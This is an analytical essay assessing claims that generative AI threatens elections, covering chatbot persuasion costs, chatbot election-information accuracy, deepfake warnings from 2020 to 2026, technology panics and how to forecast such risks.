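Chen and colleagues tried to measure this bottleneck in 2025 by spending $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to talk with a chatbot. The ads led to 55 conversations, which cost $3.68 each, including five cents of computing. If one conversation in twenty produced a lasting supporter, as they assumed from their survey experiment, the cost would be about $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered that to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, lowered it to $48. They estimated the cost for traditional video ads at $100.

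The comparison is less favorable to chatbots than it looks. Chen and colleagues assumed that a video ad in real life would have only 1 percent of the effect it had in the survey, where people had to watch it, but that a chatbot would have its full survey effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would cut the cost of the video ads to about $7 per persuaded voter. The chatbot effect should be reduced too, though probably by less, since someone who is typing replies must be paying some attention. "Persuaded" here means that a voter came to support a policy on immigrants' tuition, not that they switched candidates.

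The small number of people who would talk to a chatbot is a bigger obstacle than the price. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is less than 1 percent. If 130 million American adults saw the same ad, about 1.1 million would have such a conversation, and about 57,000 would change their minds. A state with 3 percent of the population would have roughly 1,700 of them. A chatbot twice as persuasive would change twice as many minds, but that would still be too few to matter except in an extremely close race. Getting 10 percent of people to respond would multiply the 57,000 by more than ten. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about digital content in general.

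Reach may not stay this limited. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. Voters don't have to click on an ad to get a text message, but they still have to reply and keep replying.

### Chatbots as sources of election information

Chatbots can reach many voters when voters seek them out. The Pew Research Center found that 8 percent of US adults, or about 20 million people, used chatbots for information about the 2026 election, compared with 1.1 million in the example above. Most of them presumably used an ordinary assistant with no instructions to favor a candidate, so inaccurate answers are a more obvious risk than deliberate persuasion.

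Simon and Altay describe chatbots' poor record on election questions in 2024. That February, the news outlet Proof News and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton found that five AI models often gave inaccurate or misleading answers about the US election, some of them harmful. Researchers found similar problems with three chatbots before the European Parliament elections, and somewhat better results before the British election. By 2026 chatbots were more reliable on practical questions, and an audit found them 92 to 95 percent accurate on voting logistics.

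Simon and Altay give three reasons not to worry too much about such errors. Friends and relatives also get things wrong, and people cope without dramatically changing their politics. Developers can make chatbots link to official sources or give fixed answers to important questions. People also come across other information, so a single wrong answer is unlikely to decide what they think.

This argument is convincing for political opinions but not for practical information about voting. A loyal party supporter may dismiss a false claim about her candidate, but her loyalty won't help her notice a wrong registration deadline. If 20 million people each asked one practical question, an error rate of 5 to 8 percent would produce between 1 million and 1.6 million wrong answers. Most of these probably wouldn't stop anyone from voting, because people check the answer, already know it, or ask about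 something minor. The errors also wouldn't hurt one party more than another unless its supporters used chatbots more or got worse answers. But they could still keep some people from voting without changing anyone's political views.

Simon and Altay give more weight to the possibility that chatbots will gradually replace news organizations, by drawing away their audiences or weakening their finances. They say that nobody has yet shown that this is happening, but that it could harm democratic life even if it never changed an election result.

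### AI companions and romantic partners

The last of the six arguments is that people will form lasting bonds with AI systems, which could then influence their politics. Simon and Altay reply that it is unclear whether deep relationships with AI will become common, and that people who form them still know the companion is artificial. They also doubt that a chatbot would change someone's politics much more than a romantic partner does, and there is little evidence that people change their political views to match a partner's. Couples mostly agree because people choose partners who already think like them. Couples may grow somewhat more alike over time, but shared circumstances such as children or a mortgage could explain that just as well as persuasion could. Simon and Altay think an AI companion is more likely to adapt to its user's views, which could reinforce them.

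The comparison with spouses is useful against the idea that closeness alone gives someone great political influence, but it is otherwise fairly weak. Most couples agree from the start, so they provide little evidence of how much a partner who disagreed could change the other's views. Most partners also aren't trying to convert each other, while a company or a government could instruct an AI companion to convert its user. And a spouse can't produce hundreds of words of relevant information in a second, which seems to be what makes chatbots persuasive.

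Influence between partners also tends to cancel out across a country, because some people draw their partners slightly to the left and others to the right. But if a popular AI companion leaned the same way in millions of conversations, even very small shifts would add up. Simon and Altay accept that a company might manipulate its own system, but expect that all but the subtlest attempts would be discovered and provoke a backlash. Their argument is less reassuring about a slight lean, because it would be the hardest kind to notice.

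Other researchers expect relationships to matter more. In 2025, Chen and colleagues thought chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust and feel attached to them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research on friends texting each other about voting as a sign that an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. Neither team tested this with AI. Their participants talked with an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes at a time, and none spent months with a politically slanted companion.

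## Why the essay says the alarm was exaggerated, and what that implies for forecasting

Simon and Altay describe the alarm about AI and elections as a technology panic, a recurring pattern of public alarm about a new technology that runs ahead of the evidence. They take the idea from the psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). One of her examples is the American pediatrician Mary Preston, who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Researchers later asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media. Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

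1. The public starts to worry, partly because many people believe that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it.
2. Politicians take up the worry, which can win them good headlines, and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology.
4. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and a newer technology starts the cycle again.

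The first two stages fit AI and elections fairly well, but the third fits badly because political scientists already had decades of research on campaigns, and Simon and Altay's own argument depends on that research. Orben was writing mainly about children and psychologists, who had less earlier research to draw on.

The history of media panics is also weaker evidence than it first seems. People stopped worrying about radio, but that doesn't prove radio was harmless. We remember the panics that now look silly, so we can't use a list of them to estimate how often early warnings turn out to be right.

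### Six causes of the alarm

| Cause | How it produces alarm | Support in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving claims | Companies attract money and customers when people think AI is powerful | A comparison with social media companies and their advertisers |
| Competing expertise | Public debate favors computer scientists over people who study voters | Sources on industry's weight in AI research, but no count of whom journalists quoted |
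| Market for attention | Bold claims attract more notice than cautious ones | Studies of attention on social media, not of AI and elections |
| Political opportunism | Politicians want to look active and avoid harder subjects | Argument only |
| Urge to act early | Large technologies become harder to change as they grow | A historian's theory |
| Genuine concern | People who have seen digital tools used for surveillance or hatred expect more of it | Argument only |

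As evidence of the alarm itself, Simon and Altay cite a database of about 1,500 English-language media sources, in which the share of stories mentioning "AI", "elections" and "threat" together rose after 2022 and later declined. But that share would include stories that called the threat overblown, and the trend can't show which of the six causes led to the alarm.

The first cause can also lead to understatement of the threat. Meta had an incentive to report that AI made up very little of the misinformation on its own platforms, and Simon and Altay rely on its figure.

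Simon and Altay have better evidence for a seventh explanation, the third-person effect, which is the tendency to think media influences other people more than oneself. Researchers have documented it since 1983, and Altay's work with Alberto Acerbi found that it plays a central role in fears about misinformation. However, people may show this effect because they overestimate how gullible others are or because they underestimate how gullible they are themselves.

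Fully explaining why people were alarmed would not show that they were wrong. Someone who profits from a fear, as a smoke-alarm salesman does, can still be right about the danger. The case that people exaggerated the threat has to rest on the election record and the research on persuasion. The sixth cause is even slight evidence for the alarm, because someone like Maria Ressa, who has seen what online campaigns can do in the Philippines, may know something that a researcher in Oxford doesn't.

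### The deepfake warnings of 2020

American politicians gave similar warnings before the 2020 presidential election. AllSides' *What Happened to the Deepfake Threat to the Election?* (2020) reproduces the start of a WIRED article about a June 2019 congressional hearing. Adam Schiff, the committee's chair, urged social media companies to act before viral deepfakes had "polluted the 2020 elections". The law professor Danielle Citron said deepfakes could tip an election. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected about a dozen such warnings. In one, Senator Marco Rubio compared the power of a realistic fake video to that of aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons.

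Meneses found one clear forecast to the contrary. About a year before the vote, the security company Nisos said it did not expect disinformation campaigns to use deepfakes widely during the 2020 election cycle.

Nisos was right. Shortly before the 2020 vote, a commentary quoted by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that AI-generated videos had been "little more than a cameo". Cruder material did better, and *Meme Warfare* (2021), from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of a viral video that seemed to show Joe Biden wearing a wire at a debate, when it was really a crease in his shirt. Hany Farid, who later forecast that AI would affect the 2024 vote, offered an explanation in NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* (2020). He said that "the slingshot works", comparing simple video editing to a slingshot and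 deepfakes to a bazooka.

After the election, WIRED correctly predicted that warnings about deepfakes would surge again before 2024 and that the technology would be much better by then.

The 2020 election alone gives Simon and Altay modest support. Making a deepfake then took data, time and skill, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology expected those requirements to limit the use of deepfakes. By 2024 anyone could make one cheaply. The low counts in 2024 are therefore better evidence, because the main technical explanation for a failed forecast no longer applied.

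### The warnings before the 2026 midterms

In the fall of 2023, Harvard Magazine's *AI and Democracy* reported that Nancy Gibbs, a research center director at Harvard, had predicted that history would remember 2024 as "the first AI election". Norden and Harris's *The Second AI Election* (2026) reported that, in tests, the election safeguards of six popular AI models were easy to bypass. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes the journalist Toluse Olorunnipa, who called the results of such tests "ominous". Several chatbots had produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox and of another trying to vote with a foreign passport.

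Some findings were more reassuring. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested chatbots between February and August 2026. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. But most couldn't recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

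Other warnings were about weak defenses. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported that the federal government was cooperating less with states and industry. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the country's election security could keep up with foreign capabilities.

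In 2023 people talked about Armageddon and whether democracy would live or die. The 2026 warnings are more concrete, and many rest on repeatable tests. But the tests measured what AI could produce, so the newer warnings are no better than the earlier ones as forecasts of how people would vote. Dramatic language also survived in headlines, such as Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). This comparison covers only a few articles from each period, and there were moderate voices in both. In *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026*, CivAI told election staff that AI was mostly magnifying existing threats, much as Protect Democracy had said in 2023.

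### Lessons for forecasting

The most common mistake was to treat AI's capabilities as if they were its effects. Suppose a forecaster is 95 percent sure that AI can make a convincing fake of a Senate candidate. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that someone will then release one, a 25 percent chance that it will reach most voters before anyone debunks it, and a 10 percent chance that it will then move enough votes to change the winner. Multiplying these gives a 1.9 percent chance that a fake changes the winner. If a safeguard test produced a convincing fake, the first number could rise to 100 percent, but the result would rise only to 2 percent.

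Most of the warnings were also too vague to score. Farid's forecast that AI misinformation would "definitely impact" the 2024 election would be correct if such misinformation had changed a single vote. The Nisos forecast was much better because it specified a kind of event and a period, though it gave no threshold for "widespread" use.

Headlines are also a poor guide to what experts believed. While politicians were warning of disaster in 2020, CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* reported that experts thought a deepfake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt the vote. Drozdiak (2026) reported that officials feared Russia, China and Iran might turn their AI tactics on the US midterms, but that it wasn't clear they were doing so. The headline, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, left out that uncertainty.

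Simon and Altay open their essay with three alarming quotations, but later cite better evidence that experts overestimated AI. Everyone on one expert working group's final call admitted they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role in the 2024 elections. This is only one group's recollection, and a pre-election survey asking for probabilities would have been far more useful.

The essay's own forecast has the same defects as the warnings, because it gives no threshold, date or probability. Simon and Altay say that generative AI is "unlikely to have outsized effects in the future", and in their shorter version for the Reuters Institute they say it will not upend democracy "anytime soon". They could have said, for example, that they were 95 percent confident that AI content would not move any national result by more than two percentage points before 2030. Someone would still have to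 measure the effect, but everyone would know what result would prove the forecast wrong. As it stands, the forecast will look correct whenever an effect is too small to detect, even if that effect decides a close election.

The record of failed alarms can't supply the missing probability either, because the estimate depends on how many elections count as separate trials. A rule from the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened, then dividing by the number of times it could have happened plus two. If AI decided none of the three American election cycles of 2020, 2024 and 2026, the chance for the next is 1 in 5. But Motyl and Gurley, in *Don’t Let Generative AI Distract Us from the Real Election Risks*, put the number of national elections in 2024 at more than 65. If AI decided none of 65, the chance for the next is 1 in 67.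 The true number of independent trials is somewhere in between, because those elections shared much of the same technology. The forecast therefore has to rest mostly on the reasons for thinking that voters are hard to persuade.

### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

A warning can make itself false. If people act on it and the harm never comes, it will look like a false alarm.

Meneses argues that this happened in 2020. Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against deceptive synthetic media early that year. California banned deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the last 60 days of a campaign if the person distributing it acted with malice. A propagandist might reasonably have decided that automatic filters would flag a deepfake but not an ordinary lie. Platforms may also have removed some deepfakes before the public saw them.

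This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The winning program in Facebook's deepfake detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes. Meneses also lists a cause unrelated to the warnings, the cost and difficulty of making deepfakes, and he agrees that the explanation is conjecture.

Later elections make precautions look less important. The deceptive content that Kapoor and Narayanan examined could have been made cheaply without AI, so safeguards on AI tools could not have prevented much deception. In 2026, testers easily got past the safeguards and spending on AI ads rose sharply, yet the side that used those ads most gained no visible advantage. Precautions may still have prevented smaller harms, and repeated warnings may have made voters more careful.

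Simon and Altay concede that the warnings may have been beneficial and contributed to the mild outcome. They also say it is "entirely possible" that overreacting to AI's risks does less harm in the long run, on average, than underreacting. This matters because an unlikely risk can still be worth reducing. If a swung election would do 100 times as much harm as a precaution, the precaution is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. In the Senate example, a precaution that halved the 2 percent risk would break even.

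Orben considers it extreme to restrict a technology until its makers prove it harmless, partly because this ignores the technology's benefits. But she also reports the philosopher David Collingridge's argument that by the time a technology's harms become apparent, controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. The urge to act early, one of the six causes of alarm, is therefore sometimes sensible.

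### What the alarm may have cost

Whether the alarm was worthwhile also depends on the harm it did. Simon and Altay list three harms, the first of which is neglect of other problems, such as racist harassment and AI-made fake nudes, which can drive women out of public life. They think older threats to elections, such as restrictive voter ID laws, voter roll purges and intimidation, probably outweigh anything AI can do at present.

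That ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that worry about AI took attention away from the other threats. The closest the essay comes to such evidence is a chart showing that news stories mentioning AI became more common after 2022 while those mentioning climate change became rarer. The two trends could easily be unrelated, and climate change is not one of the neglected election threats. Worry about AI could even have drawn more attention to fake nudes, since AI is used to make them.

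The second harm is bad law. Simon and Altay fear that broad rules against AI misinformation could discourage legitimate political speech, though they don't name a law that has done so. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* raises the same concern. The R Street Institute argues that further limits on AI-generated speech might violate the First Amendment and would probably do little against the threat. It prefers helping local officials strengthen their cyber defenses and educate voters.

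A dispute in New York shows how the problem can arise. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports that Democrats there asked election officials to investigate a Republican's AI ad for allegedly lacking a required label. The Republican said the ad was satire. Someone has to decide who is right, and politicians can use the same complaint to suppress satire as to stop fraud.

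The third harm is lower trust in elections. People who keep hearing that AI manipulates voters may doubt a legitimate result or see no point in voting. The third-person effect could make this worse, because people who are sure AI hasn't fooled them may still believe it has fooled everyone else.

Simon and Altay's evidence here is weaker than much of the evidence they criticize. They cite a survey by Yan and colleagues in which four out of five respondents had some worry about AI and election misinformation, and people who followed more news about AI worried more. But people who were already worried may read more about AI, and the finding doesn't show any effect on trust. They also cite a study by Thorson, which found that alarmist coverage of misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised it in print news. That study wasn't about AI or elections. The chatbot experiments they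 criticize assigned people at random and measured the opinions in question.

The idea that alarm about AI reduces trust in democracy is also in some tension with Simon and Altay's view that persuasion is difficult. If hundreds of ads barely changed whether people voted, a few headlines about deepfakes shouldn't do much to their faith in democracy. One possible answer is that people trust news reports more than ads, and that no rival campaign was arguing against the headlines. Simon and Altay say they don't want to overstate the harm that alarm does, and they expect it to be small compared with the other causes of declining trust.

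### Doubt about real evidence

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt what is real, which lets bad actors dismiss real material as fake (the "liar's dividend"). The Stanford law professor Nate Persily told Walker that this, rather than AI duping people, was the main danger.

Doubt about a real video had serious consequences before ChatGPT existed. Meneses recounts that in 2019 a video of Gabon's president, who had made no public appearance for months, triggered a coup. The military believed the video was fake, but the president later confirmed that it was real. However, people with other reasons to rebel might have acted without the video.

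Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues on whether deepfakes create general doubt. People who saw a deepfake rated every type of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the clip was fake. Participants also lost confidence in their ability to tell real from fake, whether they had seen authentic or manipulated material. However, the deepfake group saw only one short clip, and the researchers didn't check whether the doubt lasted. Simon and Altay also cite a study by Schiff and colleagues as limited evidence that politicians can benefit from the liar's dividend.

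Simon and Altay doubt that AI adds much to politicians' ability to dismiss real evidence as fake. Politicians have always denied embarrassing facts, and whether supporters believe them depends mostly on how much they already trust them. Investigators can also check a disputed image against eyewitness accounts and other photographs of the same event. This works well for a rally that many people filmed, but much less well when the only evidence is a secret recording of a private conversation, which is the sort of evidence a politician would most like to deny.

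One of the essay's sources suggests that doubt about true news deserves more concern than Simon and Altay give it. Altay and Jan Pfänder combined studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries and found that people are good at recognizing false news but tend to be too skeptical of true news. This makes fakes less likely to fool most voters, but it also means that a politician who calls a real recording fake is speaking to people already inclined to doubt it. Repeated warnings that anything might be a deepfake could make them more receptive to that claim.
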